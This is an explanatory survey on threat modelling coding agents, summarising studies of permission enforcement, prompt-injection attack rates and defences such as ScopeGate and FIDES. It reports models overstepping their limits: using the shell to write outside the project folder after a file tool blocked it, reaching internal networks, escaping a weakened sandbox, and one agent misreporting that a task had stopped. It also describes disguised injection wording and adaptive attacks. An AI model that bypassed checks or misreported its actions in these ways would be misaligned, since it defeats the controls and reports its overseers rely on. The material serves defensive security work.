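A trust boundary in a team's diagram may not exist in the running software, so the team can find every threat in the diagram and still misjudge the product. Two studies from autumn 2026 looked for such gaps in coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tried to locate the code, if any, that enforces each access rule. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) identified who has to take part before an agent can, for example, delete a file outside its project.

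### An agent compared with an operating system

Li and colleagues argue that a coding agent already acts as an operating system. It divides the computer's files, processes and network connections among its main task, its sub-agents and its background jobs, which use them through a fixed set of tool calls, much as programs use system calls. The agent also keeps memory and settings between sessions. Agents acquired these functions in about three years, while operating systems took five decades to develop the matching protections. Operating system designers also assumed that a running program might be hostile, whereas agent developers have treated the model as cooperative.

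To find out which protections agents lack, the researchers took 116 mechanisms from standard operating-system textbooks. They looked for the counterpart of each in product documentation, source code and research papers, and sorted the results into five categories.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | Works essentially as in an operating system, so existing defences carry over | Reading a file | 11 |
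| Degraded | The function exists, but its protection depends on the model's obedience or on a check that another path avoids | A limit on file paths that only the file tool applies | 26 |
| Missing | No counterpart found | A memory limit for each task | 65 |
| Mutated | Exists but behaves differently, so the usual reasoning fails | Resuming a session restores its text but not its live state | 14 |
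| Novel | No operating-system equivalent | Tokens, a computing resource that is also money | 9 |

The first four rows add up to 116, and the nine novel mechanisms also have one of the other labels.

A textbook list can reveal weaknesses that a list of known attacks would omit. For example, existing classifications of attacks on agents have no category for time, but an operating system has a clock that ordinary programs can read but not set. Li and colleagues therefore tested how agents learn the time. A false date in a note changed none of 30 decisions, because the agents checked the computer's clock. But they accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs. This could be a problem if, for instance, an agent must not deploy anything before Monday.

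The count of 65 missing mechanisms doesn't measure risk, because it gives a missing debugger the same weight as a missing safeguard for the audit log, and because a company can supply some limits from outside, such as a cap on the whole agent's memory use. The paper's title exaggerates a little. Ring 0 is a processor's most privileged mode, but an agent normally has at most its user's rights, and fewer if it runs in a sandbox that restricts which files and network addresses it can reach. Agents lack a lower internal level of authority for actions prompted by a stranger's text. Of the 11 mechanisms that carry over intact, only four are protections, and all four lie between the agent and the host computer.

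### Rules in the prompt and rules in code

Li and colleagues consider "degraded" the most dangerous verdict, because the system looks protected. They use Anderson's three criteria for a reference monitor to decide whether a product enforces a rule. A prompt that tells the agent to stay in its project folder fails all three, because the model can ignore it, injected text in the same context can override it, and nobody can verify what the model will do. A sandbox can meet all three. A hook, which is code that intercepts tool calls, meets the first two and partly meets the third.

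Anthropic makes the same distinction in its documentation for Claude Code, stating that the harness enforces permission rules, while instructions in a prompt or the project's CLAUDE.md file only shape what the model tries to do.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared a 278-word rules file with a gate, a filter outside the model that blocked forbidden requests to a test service. Behind the gate, agents attempted a forbidden request in five of 90 steps, three without the rules file and two with it, and the gate blocked every attempt. In a separate set of 45 runs with no gate and a neutral file in place of the rules, forbidden requests reached the service seven times.

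This is good evidence for the gate, but it doesn't show whether the rules file is useful, because an error in the script meant that Dhuri never ran the file at these boundaries without the gate. Elsewhere, one of the file's rules clashed with the programming tasks, and Codex CLI followed the rule, so its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. A rule in a prompt can evidently have a large effect on an agent without being a reliable control.

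### Checks that belong to a single tool

Readers often can't tell from documentation whether a rule is in code or in a prompt. Li and colleagues therefore tested 25 of the mechanisms in 13 experiments on Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Each product ran in a fresh container without internet access, and all three used the same model, gpt-6.1-sol.

In some runs, a script replaced the model and requested the action under test, to show whether the harness would block it regardless of the model's behavior. In other runs, the model chose what to do, usually five times per condition. Comparing the two kinds of run shows whether an action didn't happen because the harness blocked it or because the model didn't request it.

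The clearest result concerns writing a file outside the project folder. Gemini CLI's file tool blocks this even in bypass mode, where the user has turned off approval prompts, but its shell tool, which runs typed commands, does not. The real model wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked it. Nobody had injected any instructions, and the model used the shell to finish the task it had been given.

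In their stricter modes, Claude Code relies on an approval prompt and Codex CLI on a sandbox, and both enforced the access rules. Claude Code's bypass mode predictably allows more, and Anthropic tells users to reserve it for isolated environments. But an analyst who tested only Gemini CLI's file tool would have wrongly placed the access boundary at the project folder.

Network access followed a similar pattern. The web-fetching tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI check the address first, but in all three products a shell command could still reach a machine on the internal network. The real model did this in five of five runs with Codex CLI and one of five with Gemini CLI, and made no attempt with Claude Code. Since all three products ran the same model, the difference probably comes from each product's instructions and tools.

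Li and colleagues describe this reach as the default, but according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex turns network access off for commands unless the user enables it. A threat model should therefore record the mode and settings with each result.

Good behaviour by the model can also hide a missing check. In another experiment, the researchers changed a file while an agent was working on it. Of the three products, only Claude Code has a check against overwriting the newer version, and only in its own writing tool. The real model preserved the change in all 99 valid runs, either by reading the file again or by adding to the end of it. A test that used only the real model would have passed all three products. The diagram should mark protection that depends on the model's behaviour as a probabilistic boundary.

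Some products have a second model approve the agent's actions. This is a weaker boundary than a sandbox because the second model has to read text supplied by the agent it is judging.

### Resumed sessions and sub-agents

A coding agent keeps a transcript of each session so the user can resume it later. When Li and colleagues placed a false record in the transcript, all three products loaded it as a message from the user, in 24 of 24 runs. The products ignored records in the wrong format but did not check where a record came from.

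An attacker would need write access to the user's files to exploit this, so Li and colleagues don't class it as a vulnerability by itself, though they notified the vendors. It still matters for the threat model because the altered text returns with the user's rank in the instruction hierarchy. In bypass mode, Claude Code and Codex CLI could also rewrite their own transcripts, so a company that uses the transcript as its audit log is relying on a record that the audited subject can change.

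The products did better with permissions. A resumed session did not inherit the old session's permission mode, so a user's earlier choice to allow everything no longer applied.

In all three products, text that an agent saved in a memory file came back as instructions in the next session, like the note about 12 Hill Street. Deleting the file left a copy of the text in the transcript. If the refund assistant worked this way, an employee who found and deleted the Hill Street note would also have to look for copies.

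In all 45 runs, across the three products and three permission modes, a sub-agent could write outside the project folder exactly when its parent, the agent that started it, could. Anthropic documents part of this behaviour. Its sub-agents inherit the parent's mode if that mode bypasses permissions, accepts edits automatically or uses a model to approve actions. The intersection rule for delegation permits this, because a copy of the parent's rights never exceeds them. But a sub-agent that only needs to search some files gets far more authority than its job requires.

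Stopping a task was also unreliable. Claude Code reported stopping a background task while the process kept running. Codex CLI stopped the right process, and Gemini CLI had no tool for stopping one. A threat model that relies on an emergency stop should include a check of the computer's process list as well as the agent's report.

When a sub-agent finishes, the harness passes its report to the parent with a label naming the sender. Lampson's idealised system put this label where the sender could not affect it. Claude Code and Gemini CLI come close to this, because they alter or enclose the report so that a false label inside it can't pass for the real one. In Codex CLI, a false label looks the same as the real one. Li and colleagues did not test whether a false label changes what the parent agent does.

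### How far the experiments support the map

Li and colleagues tested 25 mechanisms. Sixteen behaved as they had concluded from documents, seven needed a more precise description, and two were reclassified from missing to degraded. Another 84 of the 116 verdicts rest only on the researchers' analysis of documentation and design. If testing changed these verdicts at the same rate of 2 in 25, about seven would be wrong, and roughly half of all 116 mechanisms would still be missing. This estimate is shaky because the 25 mechanisms were not a random sample. The researchers chose ones that they could test safely in a container and whose enforcement the documentation left unclear.

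Five successes in five runs are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 57%. The experiments used one model and ran without a user present, so they can't show how often a user would have refused approval. They also don't measure how often attacks succeed. They are much better evidence that a product lacks a particular check, because a single scripted run is enough to show that.

### The smallest group that can bring about an outcome

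Li and colleagues start from a mechanism and ask whether code enforces it, whereas Chen and colleagues start from an outcome, such as reading a password file, and ask which principals have to cooperate to achieve it. Chen and colleagues count models as principals, so the principals in a coding agent typically include the user, the assistant that does the work, and sometimes a second model that reviews requests.

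The central idea is a minimal sufficient coalition, a group that can bring about an outcome and from which nobody can be removed. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with three versions of a bank that may owe a client compensation:

- In bank A, the case handler has no access to payments, so no group can pay the client.
- In bank B, the case handler can pay directly. The smallest group is the case handler alone.
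- In bank C, the case handler can only request a payment and a payment reviewer can only approve one. The smallest group has two members.

Three measures follow. System Authority is the share of outcomes that at least one group can bring about, and it rises between banks A and B. Authority Separation is the size of the smallest group, averaged over the outcomes that are possible, and it rises between banks B and C. Principal Authority describes one participant *p*:

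*a*(*p*) = (1/*N*) × Σ 1/*d*(*p*, *x*)

Here *N* is the number of outcomes, the sum runs over every outcome *x*, and *d*(*p*, *x*) is the size of the smallest minimal coalition for *x* that includes *p*. A principal therefore scores 1 for an outcome it can achieve alone, ½ if it needs one partner, and 0 if no group needs it to achieve the outcome.

Chen and colleagues applied the measures to 599 outcomes, such as deleting files, granting access and deploying software. Each outcome has a strict test of completion. For instance, replacing a password counts only if the new one works and the old one doesn't. The researchers examined the source code and ran controlled experiments on 13 configurations of Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent.

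### What full access changes in Codex

OpenAI's documentation distinguishes two kinds of control in Codex. The sandbox limits what the agent can technically do, and the approval policy determines when it must ask. OpenAI defines full access as having no sandbox and no approval prompts.

In the mode that asks the user for approval, the assistant can bring about 318 of the 599 outcomes alone. Another 279 need the user as well, and two are impossible. This gives:

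- System Authority = 597/599 ≈ 0.997
- Authority Separation = (318 × 1 + 279 × 2)/597 ≈ 1.467
- the assistant's Principal Authority = (318 + 279/2)/599 ≈ 0.764
- the user's Principal Authority = (279/2)/599 ≈ 0.233

With full access, the assistant can bring about all 599 outcomes alone, so all three measures equal 1 (with the assistant as the only principal). Full access adds only two outcomes to those the system as a whole can bring about, while 279 outcomes no longer need a second participant. Chen and colleagues conclude that full access concentrates authority rather than expanding it.

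That is true of the system as a whole, but it could mislead a reader worried about prompt injection. The method counts an outcome as possible if it needs only the user's approval, which the method supplies as an input. An attacker who controls the assistant's next action can't supply that approval. For such an attacker, full access raises the number of outcomes the assistant can reach on its own from 318 to 599. A threat model should therefore report the figure for the assistant alone as well as the total.

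The approval must also be impossible for the assistant to avoid. Chen and colleagues distinguish a check on requests, which inspects a command before it runs, from a boundary around resources, which limits what any running command can reach. Codex's check recognises certain deletion commands, but the assistant can delete the same file in a way that the check misses. It can then delete files inside the project folder without the user's approval, but the sandbox still blocks deletions outside the folder unless the user approves them. OpenCode has a similar check but no sandbox around its shell, so the assistant can also delete a file outside the folder without the user's approval.

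Anthropic warns of the same limitation in Claude Code, where a rule about a shell command "isn't a security boundary around the program". It recommends a sandbox for protection that doesn't depend on how a command is worded.

### Two modes called Plan

OpenCode and Gemini CLI both have a Plan mode, in which the agent is supposed to work out what to do before changing anything. The results for a selection of configurations show that one can infer little from the mode's name about where each tool enforces access rules.

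| Configuration | Possible outcomes | Possible for the assistant alone | Authority Separation | Assistant's Principal Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, asks for approval | 597 | 318 | 1.467 | 0.764 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 599 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode Build | 537 | 537 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| OpenCode Plan | 537 | 537 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| Gemini Default | 552 | 79 | 1.857 | 0.527 |
| Gemini Yolo | 552 | 545 | 1.013 | 0.916 |
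| Gemini Yolo with model review | 552 | 11 | 1.993 | 0.468 |
| Gemini Plan | 76 | 69 | 1.092 | 0.121 |

In Gemini CLI, Plan mode removes the shell, and the number of possible outcomes falls from 552 to 76. In OpenCode, Plan mode blocks ordinary use of the file-editing tool but leaves the shell available, so the assistant can still do everything it could do in Build, the normal working mode. OpenCode's restriction may still be useful, since it probably stops a cooperative model from starting work too early, but an analyst shouldn't treat it as a limit on what an injected instruction could achieve.

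Reading the source code doesn't always show how an agent enforces access rules. Chen and colleagues found that an agent in OpenCode's Plan mode can start a sub-agent with ordinary editing rights. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes Plan mode as a set of permissions plus a reminder to the model. It also reports that sub-agents inherit only their parent's prohibitions, which might suggest that they inherit Plan's ban on editing. The two studies may have examined different versions of OpenCode, or the inherited prohibitions may not include those that come with the mode.

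In Claude Code, modes only set a baseline, and users can add rules that forbid particular tools. Anthropic states that these rules apply even in bypass mode. Two developers who report using the same mode may therefore have agents with quite different authority.

### Replication and separation

How adding an agent affects authority depends on whether the new agent can act alone. Suppose the shop adds a second refund assistant. If either assistant can issue a refund alone, each scores 1 for that outcome and the smallest group that can issue one still has one member. Chen and colleagues call this authority replication. If the second assistant has to approve the first one's refunds, the smallest group has two members and each scores ½, which is authority separation.

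In the backlog arrangement, the sender of a fraudulent email has two agents to fool instead of one. A diagram of either arrangement would show two agents joined by an arrow, so a reader could easily assume that the second agent is a safeguard in both cases.

Most of the sub-agents in the study have the same authority as the main agent. In Codex, each eligible sub-agent has the same score as the main agent, 0.764 or 1.000 depending on the mode, however many sub-agents there are. OpenCode has a sub-agent called Explore for looking through code, but it scores 0.896, the same as the main agent, because it also has shell access. Gemini CLI's equivalent, Investigator, scores only 0.115, which is consistent with its name.

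Model review in Gemini CLI is an example of separation. In Yolo mode, which asks the user for almost nothing, turning on review lowers the assistant's score from 0.916 to 0.468 and gives the reviewer a score of 0.450. The same 552 outcomes are still possible, but nearly all of them now need a second participant.

The value of separation depends on the participant it adds, but the measures count a reviewer who approves everything the same as a careful one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people accept most permission prompts. The measures also give all 599 outcomes equal weight, so a fall in Authority Separation could come from harmless outcomes or dangerous ones. A company can fix this by assigning its own weights.

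The results apply to particular product versions and show what is possible, not how often it happens. The researchers may also have missed some routes. A newly discovered route could make more outcomes possible or reduce the number of participants an outcome needs, but it could not do the opposite. The published figures are therefore a best case for threat modelling.

### Listing outcomes and every route to them

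A team can apply the same reasoning without 599 outcomes or any formulas. Suppose the shop's refund service enforces a rule that an employee must approve refunds above $50. Later the developers give the assistant a shell so it can compile weekly sales figures. The password for the shop's payment provider is in a settings file on the same computer.

| Route to a refund above $50 | Who must take part | What enforces this |
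|---|---|---|
| The refund tool | Assistant and employee | Code in the refund service |
| A shell command sent directly to the payment provider | Assistant | Nothing, since the shell can read the password |
| A sub-agent that has the same shell | Sub-agent | Nothing |

One participant can still issue the refund alone, even though the data flow diagram would show an approval step between the assistant and the money and a test of the refund tool would confirm that it works. Taking the shell away from the main assistant wouldn't help if its sub-agents kept theirs. Moving the password to a computer that only the refund service can use closes both of the unapproved routes. Raising the number of participants needed for an action requires closing or changing every route that a smaller group could use, so the list of routes has to be complete.

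For each route on the list, the team should also note whose text the assistant may have read beforehand, as in the redrawn data flow diagram. Neither study supplies this information. The measures count only principals who act or approve, so they leave a customer who writes a fraudulent email out of every minimal coalition and treat the assistant as paying the refund alone. As with the root of an attack tree for accidents, the outcome should be a specific harm, such as "a refund on an order that arrived safely".

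Each route then needs a test. Using a script in place of the model is better than asking the agent to misbehave, because a well-behaved model may never try. Li and colleagues also learned to confirm that the action took place before counting a pass. In one of their experiments, two agents used a fetching tool that rejected the address, so no page arrived and the search for leftover data passed without testing anything. In another, a tool printed "deleted" for a command that the harness had rejected. They eventually judged every result by the state of the container instead of the agent's report.

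These tests go out of date quickly, so a team should repeat them when it updates the harness. Li and colleagues found in tests of Claude Code version 2.1.289 that a process could read secrets held by another process of the same user. Anthropic's documentation lists a check on one form of a command that can reveal such secrets, and the check requires version 2.1.290 or later.

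## Experiments on how often agents act outside their authority

Running a script in place of the model shows which actions a harness allows, but not how often a real model would request a forbidden one. Experiments that measure this differ in what they count as a failure. A model may request an action it has no authority for without the harness executing it, and the harness may execute it without anyone losing money as a result. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper, does not count a forbidden action as a security violation if something blocks it before execution. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, recommend testing both how an agent behaved and which unauthorised effects remain possible.

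### Attacks through content

In June 2026 the security researcher David Mellafe Zuvic reported tests of 27 models in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*. The models read text that asked for a dangerous action and presented it as necessary for the user's task. An attack counted as successful if the model requested an unauthorised tool call or produced a planted secret string. The tools were simulated and no real secret could leave the test environment, so the results are rates of attempts rather than actual breaches.

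| Models | Mean attempt rate | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 12 low-cost models | 0.603 | GPT-4o-mini 1.000, GLM-4.5-Air 1.000, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.980 |
| 15 flagship models | 0.189 | GLM-5.2 0.087, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.000 |

On average, the low-cost models attempted the forbidden action about 3.2 times as often as the flagships. This matters because companies are likely to choose cheap models for high-volume work such as refunds, though Mellafe Zuvic inferred this and the sweep did not measure it. Some flagships also had high rates, and the difference between the two averages has no confidence interval. A company should therefore look at the result for a particular model rather than rely on its price.

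The wording of the attack also had a large effect. In separate runs, Mellafe Zuvic compared a crude instruction with one that made the same action look like part of the task. The disguised instruction raised the attempt rate from 28% to 100% for GLM-4.7, from 3% to 46% for Mistral Large, and from 0% to 57% for Gemma 3 12B, which would have appeared fully resistant if tested only with the crude wording.

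*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) shows that testing with a fixed set of attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, using methods that adapt to each defence. Most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. In one method, a language model repeatedly revises the attacks that scored best in the previous round. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

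Two of the 12 defences are common ways to protect an agent that reads email. Spotlighting uses special markers to help the model tell trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1%, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. The human competitors found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching. One successful attack was a fake notice about access rules that listed the attacker's steps as a prerequisite for the user's request. Repeating the request doesn't help against this, because the model is already treating the attacker's steps as part of the request.

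This casts doubt on the improvement that Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz measured in their chatbot, since they used the same prompts before and after adding the defences. However, Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and they warn that their rates for different defences aren't comparable. A small shop may never face such an attacker, but anyone can easily copy a successful prompt once somebody has found it.

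### Rates for newer models

Developers' own reports for 2026 models now include some adaptive attacks. For an Anthropic model from February 2026, VentureBeat gives these success rates:

- 17.8% for a single attempt without safeguards
- 78.6% by the 200th attempt without safeguards
- 57.1% by the 200th attempt with safeguards

If the attempts were independent, a success rate of 17.8% per attempt would give an attacker more than a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts. The measured rate was still below 80% after 200 attempts, so some situations must be much harder to attack than others. An analyst therefore can't use the rate for one attempt to calculate the risk from a persistent attacker, and needs a test with repeated attempts.

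Later models did better on some tests. The consultancy Digital Applied (2026) reviewed Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and cites a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario. The figure for the older Opus 4.8 was 2.09%. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

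The 17.8% and the 0.41% come from different tests, so they don't show that attacks became 40 times harder between February and June. Anthropic's February report gave separate results for four kinds of agent. The route of the attack also mattered for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), the model rarely failed when the attack came directly through the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content. The refund assistant gets nearly all its text by the second route.

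### What agent frameworks check by default

Mellafe Zuvic examined the public source code of three popular toolkits to see whether they check a model's requests before running them: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment services. All three let a developer choose which tools the agent can use, but by default none of them checks whether a particular call with particular argument values is allowed.

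In LangChain, for example, the code looks up the tool that the model named, usually checks that the arguments have the right format, and runs the tool. A format check can reject a refund amount that isn't a number, but it can't catch a refund to the wrong account. Stripe's toolkit adds a list of permitted actions and a restricted key, and within those limits it passes on whatever amount and customer the model supplied. The audit did not cover Stripe's own servers, which may check more.

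Mellafe Zuvic doesn't call these defaults vulnerabilities, because the toolkits leave authorisation to the developer. They still matter for a threat model. In a demonstration with a simulated payment system, a fixed script stood in for a compromised model and requested a change to the account that receives a merchant's money. LangChain's default code made the change. An analyst should assume there is no authorisation check unless the merchant's developers have written one.

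### ScopeGate and a refund

ScopeGate is Mellafe Zuvic's version of the missing check. It is a short program between the model and the tools, and no language model takes part in its decisions. Suppose the refund assistant asks to pay $40 on order 18 to the card that paid for it. ScopeGate would go through these steps:

1. **Scope.** The policy must list the refund tool. ScopeGate refuses any tool that isn't listed.
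2. **Authorisation.** Each restricted argument must have a value from its own list. The shop might list the orders that qualify for a refund and the cards that may receive one.
3. **Money ceiling.** The amount must be an ordinary number between zero and the tool's limit, say $50.
4. **Idempotency.** Trusted software must have supplied a key that identifies this refund, so that a repeated request doesn't pay twice.
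5. **Default deny.** ScopeGate allows the call only if it has passed every step. An error in the check also leads to a refusal.

An early version of the program accepted a payment whose amount was NaN, a special value meaning "not a number", because a computer does not treat NaN as greater than the ceiling. The current version requires the amount to be a number in the permitted range.

Mellafe Zuvic tried 48 prepared ways to bypass the check, such as using lookalike letters in an account name, and ScopeGate refused them all. GLM-5.2 then acted as an attacker for 40 rounds and was given the reason for each refusal. Of its 40 requests, 29 were unauthorised calls, all of which ScopeGate refused, nine were malformed and two were legitimate. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls, but ten calls are too few to rule out a wrongful refusal rate as high as 26%.

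ScopeGate would refuse the fraudulent refund on order 19, which arrived safely, if the shop lists only orders that the warehouse or the carrier has confirmed as returned or lost. If the shop lists every recent order, the refund would pass. Mellafe Zuvic requires that the lists come from data that no model has produced or influenced, and that they stay fixed during a conversation. If the warehouse scans a returned parcel during a conversation, the refund would therefore have to wait for the next conversation.

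ScopeGate also checks each argument separately. It would allow a $50 refund on a $20 order, or a refund on order 18 to the card that paid for order 17, because each value is acceptable by itself. The refund service would need to look up the order to catch these mistakes, because per-call authorisation can't detect errors that depend on facts the check doesn't have.

### Information-flow control and its cost

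Some controls look at where the information behind a call came from. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a system called FIDES, which labels data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. It works in four steps:

1. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name.
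2. The main model can pass the variable to another tool without reading the contents.
3. If it needs information from the text, it can ask a second model that has no tools.
4. Before an action with consequences, ordinary code checks the labels and refuses the call if it breaks the policy.

This improves on Biba's low-water mark rule, because the main model can keep its tools as long as the email stays in the variable.

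Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an older model. An ordinary agent carried out 152 injected tasks. FIDES carried out 21 without its policy check and none with it. Rewording an attack can't get it past the check, because an email's label doesn't depend on its wording.

AgentDojo counted three successful attacks against the full system, but the researchers reported zero because they excluded all three after checking them by hand. Across the systems they tested, they excluded attacks that the check had blocked, actions that the policy allowed, and attacks that changed the text of an answer without changing the agent's steps. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, and an attacker who can falsify a summary may still do harm. The researchers also labelled a field as untrusted whenever one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A real company doesn't have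 a list of the fields that attacks will use, and could easily mislabel one.

The cost in completed tasks was high. These are the percentages of ordinary tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| Type of task | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy check | FIDES with policy check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
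| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Adding the policy check to an ordinary agent cut average task completion across the four types from about 84% to 42%, and FIDES raised it to 50%. Part of the remaining loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes with variables. With o1, a stronger model from the same period, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. Current models would probably do better still.

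Other losses are deliberate. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. About 43% of the banking and Slack tasks require the agent to choose its steps based on what it reads, compared with 5% of the office tasks. Most of the refund assistant's work also requires this.

For such tasks, Costa and colleagues suggest letting the second model give the main one only a yes or no, or a choice from a short list. A yes can hardly contain a hidden instruction, but it may be all a dishonest customer needs. If the question is "Did the manager approve this refund?", the second model reads the false claim in the customer's email and answers yes. It is safer to ask which order the email is about.

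CaMeL, another design from 2025, uses a similar separation. As Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026) explain in *Conflux*, it derives the sequence of steps from the user's request and prevents untrusted data from changing it. An interpreter then runs the steps and applies the developer's policies at each tool call. An email could supply the address for a reply but could not add a payment to the plan. The design suits a request such as "summarise my mail and send it to my manager" much better than "deal with my inbox", which doesn't specify the steps.

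### Permissions on resources and on people

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to the resources an agent can access rather than to its tools. For example, a user can let an agent read the calendar for June 2026. When the agent makes a call, the calendar application uses the argument values to determine which permissions the call needs, and AC4A blocks the call unless the user has granted all of them. The same permissions apply when an agent uses a web browser, where AC4A hides the forbidden parts of the page before the agent sees it.

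Sharma and Grossman evaluated AC4A in case studies with Outlook's calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. An agent with permission to read June's events could not read July's or add an event on 29 June. An agent could search for flights, but it could not book one or read the credit card details until the user allowed it. The researchers triggered most of the forbidden requests themselves and don't report a completion rate, so the studies show that the mechanism works but not how much it would slow people down. Much of the burden would fall on the user, who would have to answer requests for permission. AC4A can ask a language model to grant missing permissions automatically, but its designers say that this mode isn't secure.

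AC4A can't yet express a limit such as "purchases under $200", which ScopeGate handles easily. On web pages, AC4A leaves any element visible if nobody has written a rule for it, while ScopeGate blocks anything its policy doesn't cover.

Conflux, the system that Buckley and Schroeder de Witt propose, uses the permissions of people. It allows an action only if everyone whose information influenced it has permission for that action:

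allowed(*a*) only if *P*(*u*, *a*) holds for every *u* in *I*(*a*)

*I*(*a*) is the set of principals who influenced action *a*, and *P* comes from the organisation's existing access rules. The rule works like intersecting the rights along a delegation chain, but it also includes people who only wrote something the agent read. At the shop, it would therefore block honest refunds as well as fraudulent ones, just as adding the customer to the chain would.

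Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that no action can exceed the authority of anyone who influenced it, if the system's records include all of these people. That condition is hard to meet. Suppose an attacker controls a mail filter and hides a customer's second message, which withdraws the first. The attacker has influenced what the agent does, but only the customer appears in the records.

A test on 351 symbolic cases, run without a language model, shows the problems that uncertain records can cause. In 208 of the cases the task could be completed securely, and 48 were open to attack.

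| Whose permission the rule requires | Secure tasks wrongly refused | Vulnerable cases that went through |
|---|---|---|
| Only the person who made the request | 0 of 208 | 48 of 48 |
| Everyone who might have contributed | 35 of 208 | 0 of 48 |
| Everyone who did contribute | 0 of 208 | 0 of 48 |

Good records of authorship therefore save work without reducing security. The 17% of secure tasks wrongly refused in the middle row isn't an estimate for real agents, because the cases were artificial and a real model might also refuse or fail. The AgentDojo runs in the same paper involved only reading data, so they don't test whether Conflux stops harmful actions.

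Changing the order of work can also help. At the shop, the assistant could issue the refunds that the warehouse has already confirmed before it opens the mailbox, so no customer's email would influence those payments.

A check on argument values seems the best place to start for an agent like the refund assistant. It needs no record of influence, and it takes little work if the shop has reliable data on returns. Information-flow control is more useful for an agent with many tools and varied tasks, where nobody can list the acceptable values in advance.

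### Departures without an attacker

An agent can also exceed its authority while trying to do what its user asked, as the model in Gemini CLI did when it used the shell to bypass the file tool. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that security rules should hold whether the cause is an attack, a model error or a misaligned goal.

Anthropic has measured how often its models leave a restricted environment when doing so would help them finish a task. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 successfully used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in about 3% of them, compared with about a fifth for Mythos 5.1 and well over a third for Mythos 5.

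The fall is large, but 3% isn't the rate to expect in ordinary work. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping, so the models had a much stronger incentive to overstep than a refund assistant normally has, and the everyday rate could be lower. But Mythos 5.2 said more often than earlier models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

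Some actions outside an agent's authority don't appear in any count. In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user asks the agent to change a password if there has been a suspicious transaction. With FIDES, the agent could see the amounts and dates but had not opened the descriptions of what the payments were for. It decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password. The benchmark counted the task as completed, and the action broke no policy.

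### Which numbers belong in a threat model

A rough estimate of the harm from injected emails has three factors:

expected harmful actions = *n* × *a* × *g*

Here *n* is the number of hostile messages, *a* is the share that lead the model to request the forbidden action, and *g* is the share of those requests that the software executes. The experiments on content attacks measure *a*, and tests of harnesses and checks measure *g*. None of them measures *n*, which depends on who wants to attack the shop.

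Suppose the shop receives ten fraudulent emails a month. At the average rates from the 27-model sweep, a low-cost model would request about six improper refunds and a flagship about two. If the refund service pays whatever the assistant requests, *g* is 1 and the shop pays all of them. If ScopeGate has a list of confirmed returns, *g* is 0 for these refunds whichever model the shop uses, so the check reduces the loss more than a better model does.

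Analysts can be most confident about *g*. A program that blocks a particular call will keep blocking it unless someone changes the code, settings or data it relies on. Once the team has tested every route to the action, it can record the block as a fact in the threat model.

A published value of *a* is much less reliable outside the experiment it came from. Mellafe Zuvic's results for Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, illustrate this. When the attack looked like part of the task, the model attempted the forbidden action in 52% of English trials and 4% of Spanish ones. In another Spanish test, where the attack concerned the security of card payments, it attempted an unauthorised payout in all ten trials. A threat model for a Spanish payment assistant that used the 4% figure would have badly underestimated the risk.

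Published rates are still useful for comparing models on the same test. If an attacker can keep trying, it is safer to set *a* to 1 and rely on the check. This applies to the refund assistant, because anyone can send the shop as many emails as they like.

A measured rate is more informative for accidents than for attacks, because no attacker is adapting, provided that the test resembles the agent's real work. The shop could run its own assistant on copies of old complaints, with a simulated refund service, and count improper requests and improper payments separately. If it sees no improper request in *n* trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 1% for 300 trials. At a few dozen complaints a day, that could mean an improper request every few days.

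## Incidents in deployed systems

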